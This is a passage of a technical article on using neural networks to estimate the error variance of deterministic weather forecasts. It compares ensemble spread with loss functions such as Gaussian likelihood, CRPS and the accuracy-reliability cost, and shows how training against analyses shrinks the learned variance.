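# Estimating the error variance of a deterministic forecast with a neural network

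## Forecast error, error variance and ensemble spread

A numerical weather forecast begins with an estimate of the atmosphere's present state, which a computer model steps forward in time using equations for wind, temperature, pressure and moisture. A single run from one best estimate of the present is a *deterministic forecast*. It gives one value for each variable, place and time, such as a sea level pressure of 1,004 hectopascals (hPa) at a point in the South Atlantic three days ahead, but it doesn't indicate how far that value is likely to be from the pressure that actually occurs. Weather centres usually estimate this likely error by running the model dozens of times from slightly different starting points and measuring how much the results differ. Another method, which takes much less computation, is to train a neural network on an archive of past single forecasts and their outcomes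 to estimate the likely error of each new forecast.

### The error of a single forecast

The interval between the start of a forecast and the moment it describes is the *lead time*. The starting point is the *analysis*, the best estimate of the actual state at a given time, which forecasters make by combining observations with a short forecast from a little earlier. Nobody knows the actual state exactly, because instruments are imprecise and cover the globe unevenly, but the definitions need a name for it: the *true state*. Sacco, Ruiz and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Machine Learning Techniques for Forecast Uncertainty Quantification*, a comparison of several ways to train such a network, define the forecast error as truth minus forecast. For one variable at one place and lead time $l$,

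$$\varepsilon_l = x^{t}_l - x^{d}_l ,$$

where $x^t_l$ is the true value and $x^d_l$ the deterministic forecast. A positive error means that the forecast was too low.

The error of any one forecast is a single number, and it becomes available only afterwards. What a user could act on beforehand is the distribution of errors that goes with the present situation. Call the situation $s$. The mean and the variance of the error, given $s$, are

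$$b(s) = \mathrm{E}[\varepsilon \mid s], \qquad \sigma^2(s) = \mathrm{E}\big[(\varepsilon - b(s))^2 \mid s\big].$$

The mean $b$ is the systematic part of the error, such as when a model's pressure forecasts average 1 hPa too low in a certain kind of storm. The *error variance* $\sigma^2$ measures the scatter around that mean. Its square root, the error standard deviation, has the same units as the forecast. The expected squared error is $b^2 + \sigma^2$, so a forecast can be poor because of bias or scatter, but a correction can remove only the bias.

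Turning a standard deviation into a probability requires assuming a shape for the distribution, usually the Gaussian, or bell curve. In a Gaussian distribution, 68% of outcomes fall within one standard deviation of the mean and 90% within 1.645. If the pressure forecast of 1,004 hPa has no bias and an error standard deviation of 3 hPa, the 68% interval runs from 1,001 to 1,007 hPa and the 90% interval from about 999 to 1,009 hPa.

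### One average figure is not enough

The common summary of a model's accuracy is one number per lead time, the root-mean-square error over many past cases. Suppose a temperature forecast has no bias on any day, and its error standard deviation is 1 °C on half of all days and 3 °C on the other half. The average variance is (1 + 9)/2 = 5, so the root-mean-square error is about 2.2 °C. A forecaster who uses this number to put the same 90% interval on every forecast will choose ±3.7 °C. That interval contains more than 99.9% of outcomes on the days with the smaller error standard deviation, but only 78% on the others. Its overall coverage is 89%, close to the intended 90%, even though it is far too wide on half of the days and too narrow on the rest.

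Real forecasts vary in this way. In *Characteristics of occasional poor medium-range forecasts for Europe*, Rodwell and colleagues (2012) studied six-day forecasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). One of their scores compared the forecast and actual maps of the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hPa, which shows the large-scale flow. The score was the correlation between the two maps after subtracting the seasonal normal from each. In spring 2011 it stayed around 80% and then dropped sharply around 10 April at all five forecast centres they compared. To count such drops without the effect of model upgrades, they used an archive of forecasts from a single model version and called a forecast a "bust" if the correlation fell below 40% and the root-mean-square error exceeded 60 metres. They found 584 busts between January 1989 and June 2010, about one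 day in thirteen.

Since the model was the same throughout, most of the difference must come from the weather. Rodwell and colleagues traced many busts to a trough of low pressure over the Rocky Mountains six days earlier, with unstable, thundery air to its east. In a later period that they had not used to find the pattern, errors over Western Europe were about 30% larger after the same situation.

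Some situations are also unusually easy to forecast. *Exceptionally poor and good medium-range forecasts of the large-scale circulation over Europe* (2026), which covers six-day forecasts from 1979 to 2023, found that the best ones tended to go with a "block", a stationary high-pressure system, over northern Europe. In the 2012 study, a northern European block was also the typical outcome of a bust, but Rodwell and colleagues linked their busts to the onset of blocks. A block is therefore probably hard to predict before it forms and easy once it is in place. If so, the map for a single moment does not fully describe the situation $s$, because the path that leads to it matters too.

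### An imperfect start and an imperfect model

Let $\mathcal{M}_l$ stand for running the model over lead time $l$. The deterministic forecast is $\mathcal{M}_l(x^a_0)$, the model applied to the analysis. Sacco and colleagues write the true evolution as the model applied to the true starting state, plus a term $\delta_l$ for everything that the model gets wrong along the way. Subtracting the first from the second gives

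$$\varepsilon_l = \big[\mathcal{M}_l(x^t_0) - \mathcal{M}_l(x^a_0)\big] + \delta_l .$$

The bracket is the error in the starting state after the model has carried it forward, and $\delta_l$ is the accumulated model error.

Forecast error grows with lead time because the atmosphere is chaotic, and two nearly identical states drift apart until they have little in common. Leutbecher and Palmer (2007), in *Ensemble Forecasting*, measured this growth with pairs of ECMWF forecasts that started 12 hours apart and were valid at the same time. On average over 180 cases in the winter of 2005–06, the difference between the two forecasts at first doubled about every two days. The growth then slowed, and after about 20 days the forecasts differed almost as much as two states picked at random from the climate record. The rate of growth depends on the flow, which is one reason why the error variance $\sigma^2$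 changes from case to case.

Both forecasts in each pair came from the same model, so they differed only because of their initial conditions. That difference accounted for a large fraction of the actual forecast error. Leutbecher and Palmer treat this only as a first estimate, because the difference between a 12-hour forecast and an analysis may not resemble actual analysis errors.

Model error arises partly because the equations run on a grid. Anything much smaller than a grid box, such as a single thundercloud, enters only through a simplified formula for its average effect, and the actual effect on a given day differs from that average. Model error is also linked to error in the starting state, because forecasters use the model itself to make the analysis, which is their estimate of that state. A better model therefore improves the analysis as well, and the share of the forecast error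 from each source may not change much.

### Estimating the variance with an ensemble

An *ensemble* estimates the variance by repetition. Forecasters generate $N$ plausible starting states around the analysis, run the model from each, and obtain $N$ forecasts $x^{(1)}, \dots, x^{(N)}$ for the same moment. Their mean and variance are

$$\bar{x} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} x^{(n)}, \qquad s_e^2 = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big(x^{(n)} - \bar{x}\big)^2 ,$$

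and the *ensemble spread* is $s_e$, the standard deviation among the members. In Leutbecher and Palmer's ideal case, the truth behaves like one more draw from the distribution that produced the members. The squared error of the ensemble mean then averages $(N+1)/N$ times the variance, which is 2% more for 50 members, and the spread can serve as a forecast of the error standard deviation.

Strictly, this is the error of the ensemble mean, not of a deterministic run. The ensemble mean is usually more accurate because averaging removes detail on which the members disagree.

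Hurricane Katrina illustrates what the spread can add. The ECMWF ensemble started at 00 UTC on 26 August 2005, three and a half days before landfall near New Orleans, produced widely scattered tracks. The ensemble started 12 hours later had much less scatter, and the storm went close to the ensemble's most likely track. Leutbecher and Palmer also checked the spread more systematically by sorting all grid points in 89 forecasts from early 2006 into 20 equal groups by spread. At five days, the error in the group with the widest spread was about 4.5 times that in the group with the narrowest. Part of this difference arose because some regions are always harder to forecast than others. After they removed the regional differences, there was still a factor of about 2.7, which a constant error bar could not reproduce.

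Each ensemble member takes as much computing time as a deterministic run of the same model, and estimating the variance takes many members. For Gaussian forecasts, sampling noise alone gives a variance estimated from five members a typical relative error of about 70%, which falls to about 20% with 50 members. According to ECMWF's *IFS Documentation* (2026), the centre runs 50 perturbed forecasts and one unperturbed "control" out to 15 days, twice a day. The grid spacing is about 9 km, with 137 vertical levels. The control forecast alone cannot provide an estimate of uncertainty, according to ECMWF's user guide, *Medium Range Ensemble*. In 2007, the computing time required led ECMWF to run its ensemble at a grid spacing of about 50 km, compared with 25 km for its single best forecast.

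A large ensemble can still give the wrong variance. If every member uses the same model, the differences between members sample the bracket in the error equation but not $\delta_l$. The spread is then too small, which is called *underdispersion*, and intervals built from it are too narrow. ECMWF designed its first ensembles, in the 1990s, on the view that errors in the starting state dominate. Lock (2015), in *Representation of model uncertainties for ensemble forecasts*, explains that this gave too little spread in the medium range, and that since 1998 the centre has also perturbed the model's physics at random during each run. Leutbecher, Ollinaho and colleagues report that these perturbations increase the spread considerably, for up to about three weeks outside the tropics. Even so, as of 2007, the three major operational ensembles all had too little spread beyond about five days.

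An ensemble can also have too much spread. Leutbecher, Lang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving the physical consistency of ensemble forecasts by using SPP*, found that the older perturbation scheme had come to produce too much spread in some upper-air variables. The replacement, which went into operation in November 2024, perturbs 27 elements of the model's physics. Its developers had to tune the distributions over several rounds to get the right amount of variance, so the size of the model error in an ensemble is something people choose and adjust.

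In one of Sacco and colleagues' simulated experiments, the forecast model was deliberately imperfect and the ensemble did not represent that imperfection. At the longer lead times, intervals from the unadjusted ensemble spread contained the outcome less often than intervals from a constant error bar.

Once trained, machine-learned weather models need far less computing than physics-based models, which makes it practical to run many ensemble members. Polichtchouk, Lang and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid ensemble forecasting combining physics-based and machine-learning predictions through spectral nudging*, note that machine-learned models are now also more accurate at large scales. However, models trained to minimise squared error are well known to produce too little spread, even at large scales. ECMWF's machine-learned ensemble avoids this problem because it is trained with a score for whole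 probability distributions.

### What past errors could supply

*Post-processing* is statistical correction of a finished forecast that leaves the model itself unchanged. Its simplest form for uncertainty surrounds a single forecast with the distribution of past errors for the same region, season and lead time. This needs no ensemble, and it includes model error because the past errors came from the real model forecasting the real atmosphere. However, Leutbecher and Palmer point out that the spread is then the same for every forecast with that region, season and lead time. Using only errors from days with similar weather could make the spread vary, but they expect this to leave too few samples, because a 20-year archive has few close matches for any particular state of the atmosphere.

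A neural network may be a way around the shortage. It is a function with many adjustable parameters, which training fits to a target (Scher and Messori, 2020, *Ensemble methods for neural network-based weather forecasts*). A training program feeds past cases through the network, computes a *loss*, a number that measures how bad the outputs are, and changes the parameters step by step to reduce the loss.

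A network cannot be trained directly on observed error variances, because the archive holds only one error for each past forecast. A small error may come from an easy situation or from luck in a difficult one. The variance can still be estimated by assuming that similar situations have similar variances, so that the errors of neighbouring cases together act as a sample. *On the generation of probabilistic forecasts from deterministic models* (2018) takes this approach, treating the variance as a smooth function of the inputs and fitting a very small network, with two hidden layers of 20 and 5 units, to a set of known errors.

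It is unclear whether a network can learn the variance of a new forecast from past errors alone, with no ensemble at any stage, because an ensemble directly measures how fast neighbouring states diverge on a given day, whereas a network that receives a single run has to infer this from the forecast itself and from what happened on other days.

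## Loss functions that teach a network the error variance

Since the archive holds no variances, training has to use single errors. An *uncertainty-aware loss* (Sacco and colleagues' term) depends on both the error $e$ of one past forecast and the variance $v$ that the network predicts for the same case. Such a loss can train the network if its average over many cases with the same inputs is lowest when $v$ equals the variance of the errors in those cases. Several formulas have this property, at least for Gaussian errors, and they differ mainly in how much weight they give to large errors and to stormy days.

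### The Gaussian likelihood loss

Suppose that the error has a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and variance $v$. The probability density of an error $e$ is then

$$p(e) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi v}}\exp\!\left(-\frac{e^2}{2v}\right).$$

A value of $v$ fits the case well if it gives a high density to the error that occurred. Over many independent cases the densities multiply, and taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. With a minus sign, so that a good fit gives a low number, each case contributes

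$$-\log p(e) = \tfrac12\log(2\pi) + \tfrac12\log v + \frac{e^2}{2v}.$$

The first term does not depend on $v$. Dropping it and doubling the rest leaves the minimum where it was and gives the *Gaussian likelihood loss*,

$$L_G = \log v + \frac{e^2}{v}.$$

As *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) explains, a very large $v$ makes the second term vanish but sends the logarithm to infinity, while a very small $v$ sends the second term to infinity and the logarithm to minus infinity. Near $v = 0$ the second term outweighs the logarithm unless the error is exactly zero, in which case the loss falls without limit as $v$ shrinks. Setting a smallest allowed variance prevents this. If $v$ is the same for every case, the loss reduces to squared error plus a constant, so training a forecasting network in the usual way amounts to assuming a constant variance. *Halo* (2026), on forecasting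 time series, makes the same point.

For a single case the slope of the loss is

$$\frac{\partial L_G}{\partial v} = \frac1v - \frac{e^2}{v^2} = \frac{v - e^2}{v^2},$$

which is zero at $v = e^2$. The best variance for one isolated case is therefore its own squared error, which nobody knows when the forecast goes out. A network of limited size cannot follow every case in this way, because it has to give similar variances to similar inputs. For all cases in the same situation $s$, let $m = \mathrm{E}[e^2 \mid s]$ be the mean squared error. The expected loss and its slope are

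$$\mathrm{E}[L_G \mid s] = \log v + \frac{m}{v}, \qquad \frac{\partial}{\partial v}\mathrm{E}[L_G \mid s] = \frac{v-m}{v^2}.$$

The slope is negative below $m$ and positive above it, so the expected loss has one minimum, at $v = m$. The formula comes from assuming Gaussian errors, but the minimum is at the mean squared error for any error distribution with a finite variance.

The mean squared error is $b^2 + \sigma^2$, where $b$ is the mean error, so it equals the error variance only if the forecast has no bias in that situation. With a bias of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, minimizing the loss gives $v = 2$. The 90% interval around the uncorrected forecast is then 41% wider than an unbiased forecast would need. It still contains about 91% of outcomes, but nearly all the outcomes outside it fall on one side, so checking coverage alone would not reveal the problem. Sacco and colleagues therefore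 first train a separate network to correct the forecast, then compute $e$ from the corrected value.

A small example shows how the loss separates situations without ever receiving a variance. Take four calm days with errors of 1, −1, 0.5 and −0.5 hPa, and four stormy days with errors of 3, −2, 1 and −4 hPa. The mean squared errors are 0.625 and 7.5. At the minimum, the loss in each group averages $\log m + 1$:

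| Variance used | Calm days | Stormy days | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One for each kind of day | 0.625 | 7.5 | 1.77 |
| One shared by all days | 4.06 | 4.06 | 2.40 |

A network whose inputs distinguish the two kinds of day can reach a loss of 1.77. Without that information, the lowest it can reach is 2.40. For a map with many grid points, Sacco and colleagues sum the loss over all points, which treats the errors at neighbouring points as independent.

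### The first networks trained this way

The idea goes back to Nix and Weigend (1994), in *Learning Local Error Bars for Nonlinear Regression*. They added a second output for the variance to a network that predicted a value, and used an exponential function to keep the variance positive. The target for the first output was the observed value. Maximising the likelihood gave the second output a target too, the squared error of the first output.

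They tested the method on simulated data, where they knew the true variance and could vary it with the input. After training the network on 1,000 points, they evaluated it on 100,000 new ones. The average loss (half of $L_G$ plus a constant) was 0.882 with one constant variance and 0.462 with the learned variance, compared with 0.441 for the true mean and variance. About 67% of new errors fell within one predicted standard deviation and 95% within two, close to the 68% and 95% expected for a Gaussian. The correlation between the predicted standard deviation and the size of the error was 0.55. Even the true standard deviation had a correlation of only 0.58, because each error is partly random.

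Nix and Weigend's second test used measurements of a laser's intensity. The instrument's only noise was rounding, so the predicted variance mostly described the network's own errors. They set the smallest squared error in training to 0.25, the square of the largest rounding error. On the training data, 95% of errors fell within two predicted standard deviations, but on 23,950 new points only 88% did. The network had fitted the training data more closely than the new points, so its error bars were too narrow.

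### The squared-error variance loss

Since the squared error acts as the target for $v$, a simpler loss compares the two directly:

$$L_S = (v - e^2)^2.$$

Sacco and colleagues call this the extended mean squared error, or eMSE. Its expected value in a situation $s$ splits into two parts,

$$\mathrm{E}[L_S \mid s] = (v - m)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(e^2 \mid s),$$

and only the first depends on $v$. The minimum is at $v = m$, exactly as for the likelihood loss, and the same warning about bias applies.

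The slope for a single case is $2(v - e^2)$. Apart from the constant 2, this is the slope of the likelihood loss without the division by $v^2$, so cases with large variances have more influence. If the network's variance is 10% too large on both kinds of day in the example, the average likelihood loss rises by 0.0044 on both. The average squared-error variance loss rises by 0.0039 on calm days and 0.56 on stormy days, or 144 times as much, because the stormy variance is 12 times the calm one and the loss squares the error. Overestimating $v$ by 0.5 adds 0.25 to this loss on either kind of day, although it raises the stormy variance by only 7% and nearly doubles the calm one. If the network cannot fit both kinds of day, training will therefore fit the stormy days at the expense of the calm ones.

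This weighting is hard to justify statistically. For Gaussian errors the standard deviation of $e^2$ is $\sqrt2$ times the variance, so a squared error from a stormy day is a much noisier estimate of the variance than one from a calm day. These noisier targets dominate the squared-error variance loss, whereas the likelihood loss divides by $v^2$ and so gives them less weight, in the same proportion as standard weighted least squares.

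The squared-error loss does have a practical advantage when the network's variance estimate is far off. If $e = 1$ and the network starts at $v = 0.01$, the slope of the likelihood loss is −9,900, which can destabilize training, while the slope of the squared-error loss is about −2. If the network starts at $v = 100$, the likelihood slope is only 0.01 and training may be very slow, while the squared-error slope is 198. Sacco and colleagues tried both losses because the shape of a loss can affect how fast training converges.

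### The continuous ranked probability score

Forecasters often grade probability forecasts with the *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS), and it can also serve as a loss. It adds up the squared difference between two curves. One gives the forecast probability that the outcome will be at or below each value, and the other jumps from 0 to 1 at the value that occurred. For a Gaussian centred on the forecast, with $\sigma = \sqrt v$, the integral has a closed form:

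$$\mathrm{CRPS} = \sigma\left[\frac{e}{\sigma}\,\mathrm{erf}\!\left(\frac{e}{\sqrt2\,\sigma}\right) + \sqrt{\frac2\pi}\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{e^2}{2\sigma^2}\right) - \frac{1}{\sqrt\pi}\right].$$

Here $\mathrm{erf}(z/\sqrt2)$ is the probability that a Gaussian variable lies within $z$ standard deviations of its mean. The score has the same units as the forecast and approaches the absolute error $|e|$ as $\sigma$ goes to zero. A deterministic forecast therefore gets a finite score, whereas its likelihood loss is infinite whenever the forecast is wrong.

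The slope is

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{CRPS}}{\partial\sigma} = \sqrt{\frac2\pi}\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{e^2}{2\sigma^2}\right) - \frac{1}{\sqrt\pi},$$

which always lies between −0.56 and 0.23, however large the error. For one isolated case the minimum is at $v = e^2/\log 2$, or about 1.44 times the squared error. Over many Gaussian errors the average is lowest at the true variance, because the CRPS is a *proper* loss. Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani (2025), in *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting*, define this as a loss whose expected value is lowest when the forecast distribution is the actual one. If the errors are not Gaussian, the CRPS minimum need not be at the mean squared error.

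The difference becomes clear if one of the calm days has a very bad forecast. Adding a fifth calm-day error of 5 hPa to the example gives these results:

| Loss | Growth with a large error, at fixed $v$ | Calm-day variance before | Calm-day variance after | Weight of a stormy day relative to a calm day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian likelihood | $e^2$ | 0.625 | 5.5 | 1 |
| Squared-error variance | $e^4$ | 0.625 | 5.5 | 144 |
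| CRPS | $\lvert e\rvert$ | 0.84 | 2.4 | 3.5 |

The last column assumes the same proportional mistake in the variance on both days. The CRPS figure is the ratio of the two standard deviations. This agrees with Bolin and Wallin's proof, in *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules* (2019), that the importance of a case grows with its standard deviation under the CRPS but not under the likelihood loss.

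The first two losses give the same calm-day variance after the outlier because both settle on the mean squared error when a group of days has its own variance. In a real network the groups share parameters, so it matters that the squared-error variance loss grows with the fourth power of the error. With $v$ still at 0.625, the outlier contributes 594 to that loss, while a stormy day at its best variance contributes 32 on average. *MVG-CRPS* (2024), on forecasting several variables at once, recommends the CRPS as the more robust choice for training. But because the CRPS still grows without limit as the error grows, *Fast and robust cross-validation-based scoring rule inference for spatial statistics* (2024) classes it as less sensitive to outliers than the likelihood but not robust.

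Resistance to outliers is helpful if they come from faulty data. In weather forecasting, many outliers are real forecast busts, and a user who wants to know the risk of a bust may not want a loss that gives them less weight. The CRPS also has a small disadvantage when the errors are Gaussian. Jordan, Krüger and Lerch (2017), in *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts with scoringRules*, drew 1,000 samples of 500 values from a Gaussian distribution and used both losses to estimate its standard deviation from each sample. The likelihood estimates varied slightly less than the CRPS estimates.

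The losses also differ in whether they penalize overestimating or underestimating the variance more. For a Gaussian target, Buchweitz and colleagues show that the likelihood loss penalizes a variance half the correct one more than a variance twice the correct one, and that the CRPS does the opposite. The squared-error variance loss leans the same way as the CRPS but more strongly, penalizing doubling four times as much as halving. When a network can't match the true variance everywhere, the likelihood loss will tend to produce intervals that are too wide, and the other two losses intervals that are too narrow. Buchweitz and colleagues found a similar pattern when they ranked real Covid-19 forecasts. Teams with relatively wide distributions generally ranked at least as high under the likelihood as under the CRPS.

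### A loss that also rewards reliability

A forecast is *reliable*, or calibrated, if events it gives a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time. None of the losses described so far measures this directly. *Accuracy-Reliability Cost Function for Empirical Variance Estimation* (Camporeale, 2018) proposed adding a term that does. *On the generation of probabilistic forecasts from deterministic models*, by Camporeale, Chu and colleagues, applied the method to space weather, the disturbances the Sun causes in the region around the Earth.

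The method leaves the deterministic forecast as it is and places a Gaussian around it, so that only the standard deviation $\sigma_i$ of each case $i$ is unknown. The first part of the cost, for accuracy, is the average CRPS. The second part starts by dividing each error by its predicted standard deviation, giving $\eta_i = e_i/(\sqrt2\,\sigma_i)$. If the standard deviations are right and the errors Gaussian, these ratios follow one known curve whatever the weather, and the share of them below a value $y$ should be $\Phi(y) = \tfrac12[1 + \mathrm{erf}(y)]$. Let $C(y)$ be the share that is actually below $y$. The *reliability score* is the total squared gap between the two,

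$$\mathrm{RS} = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big[\Phi(y) - C(y)\big]^2\,dy .$$

With the $N$ ratios sorted in increasing order, the integral becomes a sum that a training program can differentiate:

$$\mathrm{RS} = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\frac{\eta_i}{N}\big(\mathrm{erf}(\eta_i)+1\big) - \frac{\eta_i}{N^2}(2i-1) + \frac{e^{-\eta_i^2}}{\sqrt\pi\,N}\right] - \frac12\sqrt{\frac2\pi}.$$

(In the exponential, $e$ is the base of natural logarithms.)

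Neither part is enough alone. If a program could choose each $\sigma_i$ freely to minimise the CRPS, it would set every one to 1.2 times the absolute error. All outcomes would then lie exactly 0.83 standard deviations from the forecast, and the 68% interval would contain every one of them. The reliability score has a different weakness, because it depends only on the set of ratios. Errors of 1 and 4 with standard deviations of 1 and 2 have the same score as those errors with standard deviations of 0.5 and 4, since $e/\sigma$ takes the values 1 and 2 in both cases. Infinitely many assignments are equally good, including some that give large uncertainty to the wrong days. Camporeale and colleagues therefore combine the two in the *accuracy-reliability cost*,

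$$\mathrm{AR} = \beta\,\overline{\mathrm{CRPS}} + (1-\beta)\,\mathrm{RS}, \qquad \beta = \frac{\mathrm{RS}_{\min}}{\overline{\mathrm{CRPS}}_{\min} + \mathrm{RS}_{\min}} .$$

The minimum of the average CRPS is 0.59 times the mean absolute error. Dropping the constant at the end of the sum in the reliability score puts that score's minimum near 0.4 for a large sample. With a mean absolute error of 2 hPa, $\beta$ is then about 0.25. This choice of $\beta$ is meant to make the two terms comparable in size, and it also keeps the balance between them the same when the units change, say from hectopascals to pascals.

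Their small network outputs $\log\sigma$, which keeps $\sigma$ positive. They trained it on 70% of the data and stopped when the loss on the other 30% had not fallen for ten iterations. To avoid a bad random start, they trained five networks and kept the one with the lowest loss.

The first tests used simulated data with a known standard deviation. In one, $\sigma$ rose from 0.5 to 1.5 along the input, and networks trained on 100 points recovered it almost exactly on average over 200 runs. Camporeale and colleagues then gave the deterministic model a constant bias of 0.5. The estimated standard deviations rose, most of all where the true one was small. This is expected from the formula $b^2 + \sigma^2$, since a bias of 0.5 raises the root-mean-square error by 41% where $\sigma$ is 0.5 but by only 5% where it is 1.5. In the hardest one-dimensional test, the true standard deviation varied between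 0.01 and about 1. When the deterministic model was biased, the network's estimate was almost constant and its reliability was poor. In a test with five inputs and 10,000 training points, the estimates were close to the true values.

Camporeale and colleagues next applied the method to two existing space-weather models. One estimates the density of electrons in the plasmasphere, a region of cold plasma around the Earth, from 178 inputs. Its developers had trained and tested it on about 400,000 satellite measurements. The standard deviations that the method added were almost perfectly reliable and increased with distance from the Earth, as did the scatter of the actual errors. The other model estimates the strength of chorus waves, which scatter electrons in the radiation belts. Across 213,937 measurements, the observed frequencies differed from the predicted probabilities by at most about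 7 percentage points, and the uncertainty was largest during magnetic storms. The 7-point figure covers the whole dataset, including the training cases, so it is probably somewhat optimistic, although such a small network has little capacity to memorise so many cases.

Camporeale and Carè (2020), in *Estimation of Accurate and Calibrated Uncertainties in Deterministic models*, defended the extra term in more detail. They took 1,000 simulated cases with correct variances and shifted each variance towards that case's squared error. The likelihood loss fell from 0.45 to 0.07 (on the same scale as Nix and Weigend's cost), while reliability steadily worsened. But each shift uses the error, which is unknown for a new forecast, so a network could imitate the shifts only by memorising its training data. Averaged over unseen cases, the likelihood loss is still lowest when the predicted variance equals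 the mean squared error. Their argument is therefore about overfitting, which is a serious danger when the archive is small, and Camporeale and Carè accept that training on the likelihood does not always give poor calibration.

They also compared methods on eight public datasets, taking the median of 50 runs. They defined calibration error as the largest gap between predicted probability and observed frequency. The combined cost function gave a lower calibration error than the CRPS alone on all eight datasets, for example 2.6% against 12.5% for the output of a power plant, and its CRPS on test data was never worse. Training on the CRPS alone should favor that score, so the reliability term probably limited overfitting. The gain over simpler methods was less consistent. On a wine dataset, sorting the cases into groups and giving each group one standard deviation did slightly better on both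 measures. The comparison included no network trained with the likelihood loss, so it doesn't show whether that loss or the combined cost function is better.

In *Accurate and Reliable Uncertainty Estimates for Deterministic Predictions*, Bandy, Camporeale and colleagues (2026) extended the loss function to skewed errors and applied it to one-hour temperature forecasts for Denver airport. They trained on a year of hourly data and tested on the following six months. The deterministic forecast had a mean absolute error of 1.15 °C. Adding uncertainty brought the CRPS down to 0.83 °C, but two existing methods that used only the forecast value did equally well. At such a short lead time, either the extra inputs (dew point, wind speed and pressure) carried little information about the error or the network did not manage to use them.

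### Losses in recent work

The Gaussian likelihood loss remains common. *Forecasting the Number of Harvest-ready Fruits of Sweet Peppers* (2026) trains four networks with it and keeps each variance positive with a *softplus* function, $\log(1 + \exp a)$, where $a$ is the network's raw output. The final variance is the average of the four variances plus a term for the disagreement between the four forecasts. *Halo* uses a likelihood loss even when only the forecast value matters, because learning the variance as well improved the forecast. This is probably because the loss weights each case by the inverse of its variance, as *Beyond Static Uncertainty* (2026) derives for likelihood losses that also train the forecast value.

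A popular variant multiplies each case's loss by $v^\beta$ and treats that factor as a constant when computing the slope. This $\beta$ is unrelated to the one in the accuracy-reliability cost. The slope in $v$ is then proportional to $v^\beta(v - e^2)/v^2$, so $\beta = 0$ gives the likelihood loss and $\beta = 2$ would give the squared-error variance loss. *Deep Learning-Based Metamodeling of Nonlinear Stochastic Dynamic Systems* (2026) uses the common value of 0.5. With that value, a stormy day in the example weighs 3.5 times as much as a calm one, the same as under the CRPS. *CAAL* (2026), on predicting atmospheric properties, compares its method with this variant at $\beta = 0.5$ and $\beta = 1$. Another of its baselines trains the forecast value separately and uses the likelihood only for the variance, much as Sacco and colleagues do.

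The accuracy-reliability cost has been used mostly by Camporeale and collaborators. Hu, Camporeale and Swiger (2022) used it in *Multi-Hour Ahead Dst Index Prediction Using Multi-Fidelity Boosted Neural Networks* to add standard deviations to forecasts of an index of magnetic storm strength. For weather forecasts, Sacco and colleagues trained one network on the likelihood loss and another on the squared-error variance loss. In their simulated system with an imperfect model, the two networks were about equally well calibrated at the middle of three lead times, even though the losses weight calm and stormy cases very differently.

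## What the forecast is compared with during training

Every loss function described so far requires the error of a past forecast. Since the true state is unknown, a training program has to compute that error against the analysis or a direct observation. It can also skip the errors and train the network to reproduce the spread of an ensemble. The choice affects the variance that the network learns, sometimes by enough to make the error bars badly wrong.

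### Comparing the forecast with an analysis

Sacco and colleagues train their networks against analyses. Unlike observations, analyses have a value for every variable at every grid point and at regular times, and their errors are smaller on average. The *mean network* corrects the forecast value and learns to match the analysis. The *variance network* learns from the squared difference between the corrected forecast and the analysis.

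Let $\varepsilon$ be the error of the corrected forecast (truth minus forecast, as before) and $\alpha$ the error of the analysis (truth minus analysis). Subtracting one from the other cancels the truth:

$$x^a - x^d = \varepsilon - \alpha .$$

Only this difference is available for training. The Gaussian likelihood loss and the squared-error variance loss both have their minimum at its mean square, so if neither error has a systematic part, the network learns

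$$v = \sigma_f^2 + \sigma_a^2 - 2\,\mathrm{cov}(\varepsilon,\alpha).$$

Here $\sigma_f^2$ is the variance of the forecast error and $\sigma_a^2$ is the variance of the analysis error. The covariance measures how strongly the two errors vary together, and equals their correlation times $\sigma_f\sigma_a$. Analysis error increases the learned variance through the second term, but the third term can reduce it by more. The covariance is large for short forecasts because the analysis itself starts from a short forecast, and any error the observations don't correct remains in both the forecast and the analysis.

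Suppose the forecast error has a standard deviation of 1 hPa, the analysis error 0.8 hPa, and the correlation between them is 0.8. The network learns the variance of the difference between forecast and analysis, which is 1 + 0.64 − 1.28 = 0.36, so the learned standard deviation is 0.6 hPa instead of 1. A nominal 90% interval then extends 0.99 hPa on either side of the forecast and contains the truth only about 68% of the time. Testing the interval against analyses would not reveal the shortfall, because it contains 90% of them.

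The correlation of 0.8 is what an ideal analysis would produce. The standard way of combining a forecast with an observation weights each by the inverse of its error variance. The error of the resulting analysis is then uncorrelated with the adjustment $x^a - x^d$, because otherwise a different weight would give a better analysis. It follows that the covariance of $\varepsilon$ and $\alpha$ equals $\sigma_a^2$, and the formula reduces to

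$$v = \sigma_f^2 - \sigma_a^2 .$$

The numbers in the example correspond to an observation error of 1.33 hPa. A very accurate observation would bring $\sigma_a$ close to zero and the learned variance close to the correct value. Over ocean with no observations, the analysis is the same as the short forecast, so their difference is zero and the network learns an error variance of zero. The estimate is therefore worst where there are the fewest observations, which is also where forecasts are likely to be least accurate.

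Systematic errors cause a similar problem for the mean network. If a model is 1 °C too cold in some situation and the observations raise the analysis by only 0.4 °C, the network learns a correction of 0.4 °C. The forecast and the analysis share the other 0.6 °C of error, so comparing them cannot reveal it.

Sacco and colleagues encountered the variance problem in a simulation, where they knew the truth. They used the Lorenz '96 equations, a small chaotic system of variables arranged in a ring, and treated one long run as the real weather. They then made analyses from noisy observations of that run with a 50-member ensemble. Their shortest forecasts ran for four time steps, which was also the interval between observations, so each target analysis came from almost the same forecast as the one being tested.

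Networks trained on these analyses gave 90% intervals that contained the truth only 63% of the time. When the networks were trained on the true states instead, coverage rose to 87%. If the errors were Gaussian, the intervals had about 55% and 92% of the correct width, respectively. Training on analyses also gave the corrected forecast a larger root-mean-square error, 0.12 against 0.10. By these rounded figures, the larger error alone would have lowered coverage from 87% to about 79%, so most of the drop came from a predicted variance that was too small. The variance was too small with both losses, in simulations with a perfect model and with an imperfect one, which also suggests that the training target was responsible.

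### Comparing the forecast with an observation

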